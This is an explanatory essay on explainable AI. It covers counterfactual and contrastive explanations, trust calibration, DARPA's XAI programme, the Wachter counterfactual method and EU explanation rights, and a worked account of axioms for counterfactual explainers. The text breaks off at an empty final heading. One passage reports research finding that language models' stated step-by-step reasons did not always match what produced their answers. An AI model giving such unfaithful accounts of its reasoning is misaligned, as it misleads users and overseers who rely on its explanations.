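# Counterfactual explanations, argumentation frameworks and trust in autonomous systems

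## What does it mean to trust an autonomous system because it explains itself?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions or decisions within a task, such as a self-driving car, a robot or software that handles loan applications. Many of these systems run on machine-learning models that even their builders find hard to understand. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to make up for that with explainers, which are procedures that take a system and one of its decisions and return explanations of that decision. One popular kind is the counterfactual, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to be different. Designers often hope that people will trust a system that can explain itself, which raises the questions of whether people do and whether they should.

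### Three questions about a car that braked

A self-driving car is taking a passenger down a street with two lanes in her direction when a box falls off the van ahead. The left lane looks empty to her, so she expects the car to swerve. It brakes hard instead and stops just short of the box. The car is programmed to change lanes rather than brake hard whenever the next lane is free, but a motorcyclist she hasn't seen is coming up in the left lane.

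A passenger might ask an autonomous car, "Why did you brake?" A full answer would be true but long, and most of it would be no use to her. The car would have to report that there was a box in the lane, the sensors classed it as solid, the road was dry, the stopping distance was sufficient, nothing was close behind, and a motorcyclist was on the left.

She probably wants to know "why did you brake instead of swerving?" This is a contrastive question, and swerving, the alternative she has in mind, is its foil. With that foil, the answer only needs to mention the motorcyclist. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an example of how much a foil can shorten an answer. A software agent that acts on stored beliefs, goals and preferences has the goal of getting coffee from the office kitchen, and picks up its own staff card to get in. The answer to "why did you get your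 own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out of her office. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has two parts, that the agent's own card was available and that the agent prefers using it. When people leave the foil unsaid, as they often do, Winikoff's explainer considers every alternative that was available at that point and keeps any reason that bears on at least one of them.

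Her remaining question is "what would have made you swerve?" The answer, that the car would have swerved if the motorcyclist had not been there, is a counterfactual explanation. It is easily confused with the contrastive answer, which also mentions the motorcyclist but explains what the car actually did. The counterfactual describes a drive that never took place, and it can be false even when the contrastive answer is true. If roadworks had also closed the left lane, for example, the motorcyclist would still have been a good reason not to swerve, but the car would have braked even without the motorcyclist.

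(The word "counterfactual" also covers a question that runs the other way. In an earlier paper, *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* (2024), Winikoff uses it for "what would happen if...?", where the person supplies the change and the system supplies the outcome. The passenger supplies the outcome and wants the change.)

The questions also require different engineering. A log of which software modules selected the brake is enough to answer the plain question. To answer "why not swerve?", as Winikoff points out, the explainer needs either a record of the possible alternatives or some way of exploring what might have happened. One way to keep such a record is to store the car's reasons as a graph of arguments that attack one another.

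### Trust, and whether the system deserves it

Trust, as used here, is a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake. This is close to a 1995 definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), found to be the most widely used. Lee and See prefer to call trust an attitude, to distinguish it from reliance, which is the behaviour of following the system's advice or handing it the task. The distinction is useful under either definition, because someone may trust a self-driving car but drive herself because she likes driving, or distrust it but ride in it because the last bus has gone.

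In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) argue that there is no trust where the user sees no risk, so an experiment that only asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and Jacovi and colleagues define it relative to a "contract", which is something specific the user counts on the system to do. A system is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract. A car might be trustworthy about not hitting motorcyclists but not about arriving on time. On their account, trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the system better or worse would change the trust. Their example of unwarranted trust is trust caused by a slick interface. A company with a large budget may well produce both a good model and a slick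 interface, but a user who trusts the model because of the interface would go on trusting it if the model got worse.

Calibrated trust is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Lee and See describe failures in both directions. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, an automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected the automated controllers, and the mills lost some of their benefit. Calibrated trust is usually also warranted, but it need not be. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. For example, the user who trusts a model because of its handsome screen has appropriate but unwarranted trust for as long as the model stays good.

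Raising trust does not by itself make an explanation useful. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) treats calibrated trust, rather than higher trust, as the requirement, and Jacovi and colleagues count warranted *distrust* among the proper aims of explanation. They also describe a case in which an explanation helps without improving the model. A classifier that is right only half the time on a two-way choice does no better than chance. But if its errors follow a pattern and an explanation reveals that pattern, the user can rely on the classifier for the cases it handles well and ignore it for the rest.

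### From explanation to good use

The usual hope is that an explanation improves a person's understanding, that understanding produces the right amount of trust, and that this trust leads to good use. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a large literature review, says that explanations help shape the user's mental model, or working picture of how a system behaves, which then shapes performance, trust and reliance. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) still relies on much the same sequence. On this account, the passenger hears about the motorcyclist, learns that the car checks the next lane, comes to trust it in traffic and stops reaching for the wheel.

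Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, named the assumption that explainability fosters trust the "explainability-trust hypothesis". Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, give a reasonable argument for it, starting from the idea that trusting something means relying on it without monitoring it. An explanation can help justify the belief that a system is trustworthy, which gives the user less need to monitor it. This argument holds only if every step succeeds, and there are problems with each one.

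An explanation may not lead to understanding, because it may be wrong about the system. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the decision. Suppose a sensor glitch made a car brake, and a separate text-writing module then cited a motorcyclist as a plausible reason. The passenger would misunderstand why the car braked. Language models can have this problem too. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) cites work by Turpin in which the step-by-step reasons that models wrote before an answer did not always match what produced the answer.

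Faithful explanations can also fail if the listener lacks the knowledge to connect them to. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge and shows that, in this model, the search can fail even with perfect communication and aligned incentives. More knowledgeable explainers may find explaining harder. This is a theoretical result and may not carry over neatly to real conversations.

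It is much easier to make people feel they understand a system than to help them understand it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants looked at XAI charts with and without explanations written by a language model. The explanations raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust, but people can be mistaken when they rate their own understanding. There is reason to worry about this because, in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

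Jacovi and colleagues argue that an explanation creates trust through the system's reasoning only if the user understands how the system really reasoned and that reasoning matches the user's prior idea of good reasoning. A passenger who doesn't know how a careful driver treats the next lane gains nothing from even a clear explanation of how the car treats it. A passenger who does know may find that the car falls short, in which case understanding lowers trust, as it should. According to the survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), Kästner and colleagues offered this as one possible reason why experiments on whether explanations increase trust had produced mixed results.

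IZEW, the University of Tübingen's ethics centre, raises a more basic doubt. People need trust where they are uncertain, and transparency removes uncertainty, so a really good explanation might reduce the need for trust. This seems right for a single decision that the passenger can check for herself, but less so for the many later decisions she will not check.

Explanations can also make people trust a system without helping them understand it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the presence of explanations as a general sign of competence, without weighing their content, and so relied on the system too much. The paper also reports a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent rationales from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong.

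Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. The association is real but weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation, and it doesn't show whether the trust was deserved.

Trust influences whether people rely on a system but doesn't determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it, but don't have time to turn it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In a study of 249 people, also described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have taken.

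Explanations can fail to help professionals too. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a study in which fraud analysts at Feedzai, a financial start-up, judged real past transactions whose true status the researchers knew. Three popular explanation methods did not improve the analysts' decisions compared with showing them the model's prediction alone. In the question-answering setting of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), however, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The content of an explanation can therefore affect reliance a good deal, and a study that measured only trust would not have detected this. Most studies measure trust, usually with questionnaires, a method that *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) avoids because of its known faults.

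### Who is asking

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) treat explanations as a way to satisfy the interests and needs of particular groups of people. If they are right, whether an explanation of the braking is good depends on who it is for.

The passenger wants a quick explanation of one surprising event, and the contrastive answer is enough. An operator who sends such vehicles out on jobs has to decide which job to give them next. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) uses the example of such an operator, who needs to understand how the vehicle makes decisions in general, including where it is weak. Explaining why it stopped in front of a box on one occasion would add little to that understanding.

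An accident investigator may not need to trust a self-driving car, because they don't rely on it for anything. Winikoff imagines an investigator questioning a car that has hit a pedestrian. When asked why it didn't stop, the system answers that a car was close behind and that no alternative manoeuvre was possible. The investigator keeps asking about the second reason and eventually learns that the image-processing module had failed to classify the pedestrian as human because of the packages the pedestrian was carrying, so the system had given priority to avoiding the cars around it. The first answer was not false, but an investigator who stopped there would have missed the fault. This kind of user needs answers whose parts can be questioned separately, and a tamper-proof log.

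Jacovi and colleagues point out that a loan officer who uses an AI credit score risks lending to someone who defaults, while the applicant risks a refusal, or a higher interest rate, on a loan they deserve. The officer needs to know when the score is likely to be wrong. The refused applicant has more use for a counterfactual, such as that a higher salary would have led to approval, because it identifies something that might change. The counterfactual might also convince the applicant that the refusal was fair, even though it is no evidence of fairness.

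### DARPA's programme, 2017 to 2021

The best-known programme to make trust through explanation an official goal was XAI, which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from May 2017 to 2021. According to Gunning and Aha, it was meant to let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems, so its stated aim was calibrated trust from the start. Eleven teams built explainable systems and another worked on the psychology of explanation. In the psychology team's model, an explanation shapes the user's mental model, which in turn affects task performance and whether the user's trust is appropriate. The model also included measurements to take along the way.

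A slide in Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) lists questions a user should be able to ask the machine, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?" The list does not include the passenger's last question, what would have made the system do something else, although one of the teams, led by Charles River Analytics, worked on describing how changes in the inputs would change the outcome.

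*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a slide talk by DARPA's Matt Turek, summarised the lessons of the programme's user studies, which had involved 12,700 participants by July 2021. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. The talk's only finding about trust was that letting users advise the system raised trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved.

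## Why are counterfactuals favoured as explanations?

Gunning's list omits the question of what would have made the system do something else, which researchers have studied extensively. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) counted 100 distinct methods for answering it in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*. The reasons for favouring counterfactuals are philosophical, psychological, practical and legal. Each faces a serious objection, and most of the objections are easiest to see in a small worked example.

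### The nearest input with a different output

A machine-learning model takes facts about a case as input and returns an output, such as a credit score. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining an output by searching for the input closest to the real one that gets a different output, then reporting how the two inputs differ. In the paper's example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Many later methods are variations on this one.

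Write $x$ for the actual input, $f$ for the model, $y'$ for the desired output and $d$ for a measure of the distance between two inputs. The counterfactual $x'$ is the solution of

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

The squared term is large when the output misses the target, and $d$ is large when $x'$ is far from the real case. $\lambda$ sets how much a miss matters compared with distance. Wachter and colleagues keep the model fixed and find the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, then raise $\lambda$ and search again until the output is close enough to the target.

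Suppose a lender grants a loan if 2 × income + years employed − 9 is at least 0, where income is in units of $10,000 and years employed counts only the applicant's present job. Alice earns $20,000 and has been in her job for one year. Her score is 4 + 1 − 9 = −4, so the lender refuses her. Either an income of $40,000 or five years in the job would raise her score to 0.

Whether Alice is told about a higher income or longer employment depends on how distance is measured. The simplest choice is to add up the changes in each number, which is called the Manhattan distance. The higher income changes one number by 2 and the longer employment changes the other by 4, so the explanation is about income. The search gets closer to this counterfactual as $\lambda$ increases. With $\lambda$ = 1 the best candidate is an income of $38,750, which still scores −0.25, and with $\lambda$ = 10 it is $39,875.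 But if the lender had recorded income in thousands of dollars, the same raise would count as 20 instead of 2, and Alice would be told about her years in the job even though the lending rule was the same.

To avoid this kind of accident, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's typical spread in the data, measured by the median absolute deviation (the median of people's distances from the median). If the spread is $10,000 for income and four years for employment, Alice's raise counts as 2 and her longer employment as 1, so she hears about employment. If the spread for employment is two years, both count as 2. An income of $30,000 with three years in the job also counts as 2, as does every other mixture that just reaches the threshold. The formula then gives no basis for choosing which of these to tell her.

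Straight-line distance in the original units gives another answer, an income of $36,000 and 1.8 years in the job. It tends to spread small changes over every feature, whereas the Manhattan distance tends to change only a few. Wachter and colleagues prefer the Manhattan distance because an explanation with fewer changes is easier to convey.

They also use real data to show how much the choice of distance measure matters. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With squared straight-line distance, unadjusted for spread, the counterfactual that would have made the prediction average included a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. With the scaled Manhattan distance,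 the student only needed an exam score of 34.9.

An input very close to the original can also be useless as an explanation. Changes too small to see can make an image classifier label an image differently. Researchers call these changes "adversarial perturbations" and study them as attacks. Wachter and colleagues point out that finding one is the same computation as finding a counterfactual. They conclude that whether the alternative is possible matters at least as much as how close it is.

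### Causes and contrasts

The philosophical argument starts with David Lewis, who held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. He understood causes through counterfactuals. On the simplest version of this view, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. To test this, we consider the possible worlds where the first event did not happen and pick the one most like the actual world. If Lewis was right, a true statement about what would have changed a decision explains the decision by giving information about its causes. Counterfactual explanations use a more modest version of his nearest world, the input nearest to the original that would have changed the decision.

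Peter Lipton argued that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, such as why a car braked instead of swerving, it is enough to cite a relevant difference between them. A counterfactual that changes as little as possible is similarly brief, because it leaves out everything that the actual and imagined cases have in common.

The foil in a counterfactual explanation may not be the one the asker had in mind, because someone has to choose the target output before the search can start. Even for a loan, where the choice looks obvious, Alice's "why did you refuse me?" could be several different questions. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reports a classification by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who distinguish contrasts between two properties of one thing, between two things, and between two times. Alice might want to know why the lender refused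 her instead of offering a smaller loan, why it refused her but accepted her colleague Ben, or why it refused her this year after accepting her last year.

Suppose she is asking about Ben, who also earns $20,000 but has been in his job for six years, which gives him a score of 1. The right answer is that he has been in his job longer. However, the explainer would produce an explanation based on income if it used the plain Manhattan distance, even though she and Ben earn the same.

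Even when someone is compared with a known person, the explanation for their different outcomes can vary. In *Modeling Contrastiveness in Argumentation*, Borg and Bex consider John, who got a loan, and Harry, who didn't. The reason might be that John earns more than 100,000, or that only one loan was available and John applied first. In the second case, searching Harry's financial details would not reveal the reason.

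Van Bouwel and Weber also deny that every why-question has a hidden foil. They think people who ask out of curiosity often want the whole causal chain. Most of the researchers Miller reviews disagree, and he sides with them, but he accepts that a foil can be hard to identify. He suggests asking the person for it or inferring it from what they would have found normal. This seems a good reply where the system can hold a conversation, but it doesn't help much with a refusal letter.

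### How people explain things to each other

Miller's own argument is psychological. He surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation, mostly from social science, and concluded that people ask why something happened rather than a particular alternative (the "foil"), expect to hear one or two causes rather than all of them, and find causes more satisfying than probabilities. There is also evidence that people use counterfactuals to judge causes. In an experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues, which Miller describes, participants watched two balls collide and had to determine what would have happened without the collision. Eye-tracking showed that they followed the path one of the balls would have taken.

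If people already think this way, a counterfactual should be easy for them to understand. Stepin, Catalá and colleagues (2019), in *Paving the way towards counterfactual generation in argumentative conversational agents*, expected users to find virtual assistants much more acceptable if they could produce counterfactuals. The psychologist Ruth Byrne (2019), in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, agrees that counterfactuals can help make a system's decisions intelligible, but warns that some improve understanding more than others.

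The argument's weakness is that most of this evidence concerns counterfactuals people think up themselves, which may not be the nearest ones. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney and colleagues (2022) asked people to explain a program's mistakes about handwritten digits and doodles by editing the images, and compared the results with those of several algorithms. People made larger edits than necessary, which brought the image closer to a typical member of the other class. According to Keane and colleagues, experiments by Förster's group at the University of Ulm similarly found that people rated explanations that changed two or three features much more highly than those that changed only one.

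These results count against smallness as a measure of a good explanation, but not against counterfactuals in general. They suggest that designers should have tested their methods on people, and many did not. Delaney and colleagues state that only 7% of methods have had user tests, a figure that comes from Keane and colleagues. But Keane and colleagues originally reported that, of the 100 papers that proposed a method, 25 tested it on users and 7 compared it with another method on users. Of all 117 papers in their survey, 36 (31%) included some kind of user study.

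The 7% is the share of papers with a comparative test. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* wrongly repeats it as the share with any user evaluation. Even on the correct figures, three quarters of the methods came with no evidence that their explanations helped anyone. Keane and colleagues made their count in 2021, so it leaves out newer work, including experiments on whether counterfactuals raise trust.

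Miller observes that when an explainer's goal is to generate trust, persuading the listener could sometimes matter more than conveying the true cause, and a less likely but more convincing explanation might serve better. An explanation that suits human habits of thought is likely to be persuasive whether or not it is faithful. The psychological argument therefore gives more reason to expect that counterfactuals will raise trust than that they will raise it when it is deserved.

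### Advice for a refused applicant

The practical argument for counterfactuals is that they can tell people what to do next. Keane and colleagues contrast them with an explanation that only compares a rejected loan applicant to similar people who were also rejected, which leaves the applicant with nothing to try. If Alice learns that she needs an income of $40,000, she has something to aim for. Researchers call this kind of advice "algorithmic recourse", and a feature "actionable" if the person can change it.

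Not every feature is actionable. In the law-school example, the network treated Black students worse, and the counterfactual for one of them was being white with an exam score of 33.5. The student cannot change their race, but the counterfactual is still useful because it shows that the prediction depended on race, and the student might use it to contest the decision.

When a counterfactual is meant as advice, designers can stop the search from changing features such as race. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, so that someone who can't use one might use another. This would also help when two counterfactuals are equally near, since the lender could tell Alice about both her income and her years in the job and let her choose. The lender still might not know which changes are possible for her. It can safely assume that no applicant can change their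 race, but it doesn't usually know whether a particular applicant could double her salary.

A deeper problem is that Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual with all other variables held constant, but in real life changing one variable often changes others. Suppose Alice takes the advice and finds a new job that pays $40,000. Her years in the job fall to zero, so her score is 8 + 0 − 9 = −1, and the lender refuses her again because with no years in the job she needs $45,000.

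A counterfactual can also make approval seem further away than it is. If the lender tells her that she needs five years in the job, she will expect to wait four more. But if her pay rises by $5,000 a year, she will qualify after two years, with an income of $30,000 and three years in the job. In both cases the counterfactual was true of the model but misleading about what she should do. Keane and colleagues cite Barocas and colleagues for the general point that there is a gap between a model's features and actions in the real world.

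Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method naively assumes independence. They reply that an accurate causal model is very hard to build and to explain to the public, and that people can also use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes. The second reply is a good defence of using counterfactuals to find mistakes. If a clerk typed $20,000 when Alice earns $40,000, correcting the entry changes nothing else about her, and she learns from the counterfactual that she was refused the loan because of the mistake. The reply is a much weaker defence of using counterfactuals as advice. Even a causally accurate counterfactual describes the current model, which the lender may have replaced by the time Alice applies again.

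### Explaining without opening the model

Wachter and colleagues' main argument was legal. They held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, part of the law's non-binding preamble. Articles 13 to 15 give people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but they read this as requiring only a general overview of the system.

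They proposed that organisations should give counterfactuals anyway, for both favourable and unfavourable decisions. A counterfactual describes how a decision depends on facts about the applicant, not how the model works internally. The lender can therefore provide one without revealing the whole model, which may be a trade secret. The applicant can also use it without having to understand the model, which would be difficult because even the small law-school network has 941 weights, the numbers that govern its behaviour, and the large networks of the time had more than ten million.

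European law has since moved towards explaining individual decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile-phone company had turned away a customer after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the system actually applied to their data. It also suggested that it might be enough to tell them to what extent different data would have changed the result, which comes close to endorsing counterfactuals.

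Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to explanation. It covers significant decisions that rest on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, and entitles the affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Alice's case would probably qualify because, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

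It is less clear when she could use this right. The main rules for such systems were due to apply from August 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation has delayed them until 2 December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the delayed requirements are those in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those delayed. Applicants may therefore find it hard to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

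A single counterfactual might not satisfy Article 86. If the lender tells Alice only about her income, it leaves out her years in the job, which are surely one of the main elements of the decision. Keane and colleagues also doubt the legal argument because it assumes that people find counterfactuals comprehensible, which researchers have yet to establish sufficiently.

The most serious objection is that an explanation that doesn't reveal how the model works can also hide its faults. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. In their final results for the law-school network, none of the white students' counterfactuals changed race, so a white student who read only their own explanation would have had no reason to suspect that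 the network was using it.

When several counterfactuals are equally near, an organisation such as a lender can choose one that makes its model look fair. Keane and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people could be misled into trusting a model more when its explanations avoided sensitive features such as race and gender. Those explanations were not counterfactuals, but counterfactuals could probably mislead people in the same way. Wachter and colleagues themselves recommend detecting systematic bias through statistical analysis of large numbers of decisions, which an individual applicant has no means of carrying out.

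## What kinds of counterfactual are there, and can one explainer have every desirable property?

When the lender tells Alice that an income of $40,000 would have got her the loan, it gives her one kind of counterfactual. It could instead have named a fact about her whose absence would have changed the decision, or an income at which no applicant would be refused. Each kind guarantees something different. *Ranking counterfactual explanations* (2025) notes that researchers had developed axioms for explanations of why a decision was made, but not for counterfactuals. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) propose nine axioms for counterfactuals. They prove that no explainer can satisfy all nine, and that certain sets of the axioms pick out five types of counterfactual.

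### Where to take a friend

Their running example is a program that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. It picks the beach on hot days. It picks the mountain if the day is mild and she likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema. That makes nine possible cases, or "instances", numbered here as in the paper:

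| | climbing | reading | skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **hot** | 1: beach | 6: beach | 7: beach |
| **mild** | 2: mountain | 8: cinema | 9: cinema |
| **freezing** | 5: cinema | 3: cinema | 4: mountain |

An explanation is a set of values with at most one for each feature, such as {hot} or {mild, reading}. It can work in two ways. "If it had not been hot, the decision would have been different" points to part of the actual case, which Amgoud and Cooper call a necessary reason. "If it had been mild, the decision would have been different" points to something absent from the actual case, which they call a sufficient reason. (Other researchers use the second term differently. For Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, a sufficient reason explains why the decision *was* made.)

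### The five types

Here $x$ is the instance, $\kappa(x)$ is the decision about it, and $E$ is an explanation. Each type of explanation is either local, explaining the decision about one instance, or global, explaining a decision wherever the program makes it.

A **global necessary reason** for a decision is a non-empty set $E$ of values such that any instance missing at least one of them gets a different decision. Every value in $E$ must therefore be "core" to the decision, which means that all instances with that decision share it. Hot is core to the beach. The mountain has no core values because instances 2 and 4 have nothing in common, and the cinema has none either.

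A **sceptical necessary reason** is local. It is a part $E$ of $x$ such that changing all the values in $E$, to any other values, always changes the decision if the rest of $x$ stays the same. In instance 2, {mild} qualifies because the decision is the beach on a hot climbing day and the cinema on a freezing one. {climbing} also qualifies, but {mild, climbing} does not, because changing both values could produce a freezing day with skiing, for which the decision is again the mountain.

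A **global sufficient reason** is a set $E$ such that no instance containing it gets the decision $\kappa(x)$. Both {mild} and {freezing} rule out the beach. Any complete description of a day on which the program picks something else also does, so instance 1 has eight of these reasons.

A **sceptical sufficient reason** is a global sufficient reason that shares no value with $x$, so everything in it would be new.

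A **credulous sufficient reason** consists of the values that would turn $x$ into some particular instance $y$ with a different decision. In symbols, it is $y \setminus x$, the values that $y$ has and $x$ lacks, where $\kappa(y) \neq \kappa(x)$. Skiing is a credulous sufficient reason for instance 3, because the program picks the mountain on a freezing day with skiing. It is not a sceptical one, because the program still picks the cinema on a mild day with skiing.

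For the first three instances, the five types give the following explanations. A number stands for all the values of that instance.

| Type | Instance 1 (hot, climbing: beach) | Instance 2 (mild, climbing: mountain) | Instance 3 (freezing, reading: cinema) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | {hot} | none | none |
| Sceptical necessary | {hot}, {hot, climbing} | {mild}, {climbing} | none |
| Global sufficient | {mild}, {freezing}, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 9 | {hot}, {reading}, 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | {hot}, 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 |
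| Sceptical sufficient | {mild}, {freezing}, 3, 4, 8, 9 | {hot}, {reading}, 3, 6, 7 | {hot}, 1, 2, 7 |
| Credulous sufficient | {mild}, {freezing}, 3, 4, 8, 9 | {hot}, {freezing}, {reading}, {skiing}, 3, 6, 7 | {hot}, {skiing}, 1, 2, 7 |

Every global necessary reason is also a sceptical one, and every sceptical sufficient reason is also a credulous one.

### The nine axioms

Each axiom is a condition that an explainer must satisfy for every classifier and every instance. Three of them (Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness) come from *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2022). In the last axiom, $x_{\downarrow E}$ means $x$ with the values in $E$ replacing its own.

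- **Success:** the explainer always returns at least one explanation.
- **Non-Triviality:** it never returns the empty set as an explanation.
- **Equivalence:** instances with the same decision get the same explanations.
- **Feasibility:** every explanation is part of the instance, $E \subseteq x$.
- **Coreness:** every explanation contains only values that are core to the decision.
- **Sceptical Validity:** any instance that differs from $x$ in exactly the values in $E$ gets a different decision.
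- **Novelty:** explanations share nothing with the instance, $E \cap x = \emptyset$.
- **Strong Validity:** no instance that contains $E$ gets the decision $\kappa(x)$.
- **Weak Validity:** putting $E$ into the instance changes the decision, $\kappa(x_{\downarrow E}) \neq \kappa(x)$.

Some axioms imply others. Coreness implies Feasibility, for example, and Strong Validity implies Weak Validity.

### Why no explainer satisfies all nine

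An explainer that never returns anything satisfies every axiom except Success, because the other eight only restrict what an explainer may return. Conflicts therefore arise only when the explainer must return something, as Success requires. All seven incompatible sets of axioms that Amgoud and Cooper identify include Success.

One of these sets is Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity. Instance 3, a freezing day with reading on which the decision is the cinema, proves that they conflict. Feasibility limits the explanation to {freezing}, {reading}, both or the empty set, and all four fail Sceptical Validity. {freezing} fails because a mild day with reading also leads to the cinema, and {reading} fails because a freezing day with climbing does too. Both together fail because changing them could give a mild day with skiing, which again leads to the cinema. The empty set fails because changing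 nothing leaves the decision as it was. An explainer that satisfies Feasibility and Sceptical Validity therefore cannot explain instance 3, and so violates Success.

Success, Novelty and Strong Validity also conflict. Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and is on when exactly one of them is up (an "exclusive or"). Both switches are down, so the lamp is off. Novelty allows an explanation to include only values that the switches don't have now, so the candidates are "upstairs switch up", "downstairs switch up", both and the empty set. Strong Validity requires the lamp to be on in every arrangement that contains the explanation. But the lamp is off when both switches are up, and that arrangement contains all four candidates, so none of them qualifies and Success fails. Flicking one switch would turn the lamp on only if the other stayed down.

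The same lamp example shows that no explainer can satisfy Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty together. The lamp is off when the switches are down and when they are up, so Equivalence requires the same explanation for both cases. Novelty requires that this explanation share no value with either case. The two cases together contain every possible value, so the only explanation left is the empty set.

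The other four conflicts are simpler:

- Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness fail together when a decision has no core values, as with the mountain.
- Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty fail because a non-empty explanation can't be part of the instance and also share nothing with it.
- Success, Feasibility and Weak Validity fail because putting an instance's own values back into it changes nothing.
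- Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility fail when two instances with the same decision have no values in common.

Any other combination of axioms is possible, provided it respects the implications between them. Amgoud and Cooper's proof implies that an explainer that always returns an explanation can satisfy at most six of the nine axioms. The explainer that returns all global sufficient reasons satisfies six, but it satisfies Sceptical Validity trivially, because that axiom only tests explanations that are part of the instance.

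That explainer always returns an explanation because it is allowed to describe a completely different case. Six of its eight explanations for instance 1 describe whole days. In a loan decision, this would be like telling Alice that the lender would have accepted her if all her details had matched Ben's.

### What the axioms pick out

Amgoud and Cooper's representation theorems characterise the explainers that satisfy a given set of axioms. An explainer satisfies Coreness and Non-Triviality if and only if everything it returns is a global necessary reason. The same equivalence holds between Feasibility and Sceptical Validity together and sceptical necessary reasons; Strong Validity and global sufficient reasons; Novelty and Strong Validity together and sceptical sufficient reasons; and Novelty and Weak Validity together and credulous sufficient reasons.

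These theorems help sort explainers but are not very surprising, because several axioms nearly repeat the definitions. Strong Validity, for example, requires everything the explainer returns to meet the definition of a global sufficient reason.

The theorems also don't rule out a sixth type. In an appendix, Amgoud and Cooper use an explainer that returns the *old* values that would have to change to reach some instance with a different decision. Given instance 3, it returns {freezing}, {reading} and {freezing, reading}. It satisfies Success, Non-Triviality and Feasibility, and one could reasonably call its output credulous necessary reasons, which would be a sixth type.

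*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) already describes something close to it, a necessary reason for which at least one way of changing the values must change the decision, but not every way has to. Amgoud and Cooper dismiss such reasons as "of no use to a human user" because they don't specify which change works. That seems too harsh, because someone who learns that changing the activity could have changed the decision on a freezing day has only two other activities to try.

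### What existing explainers return

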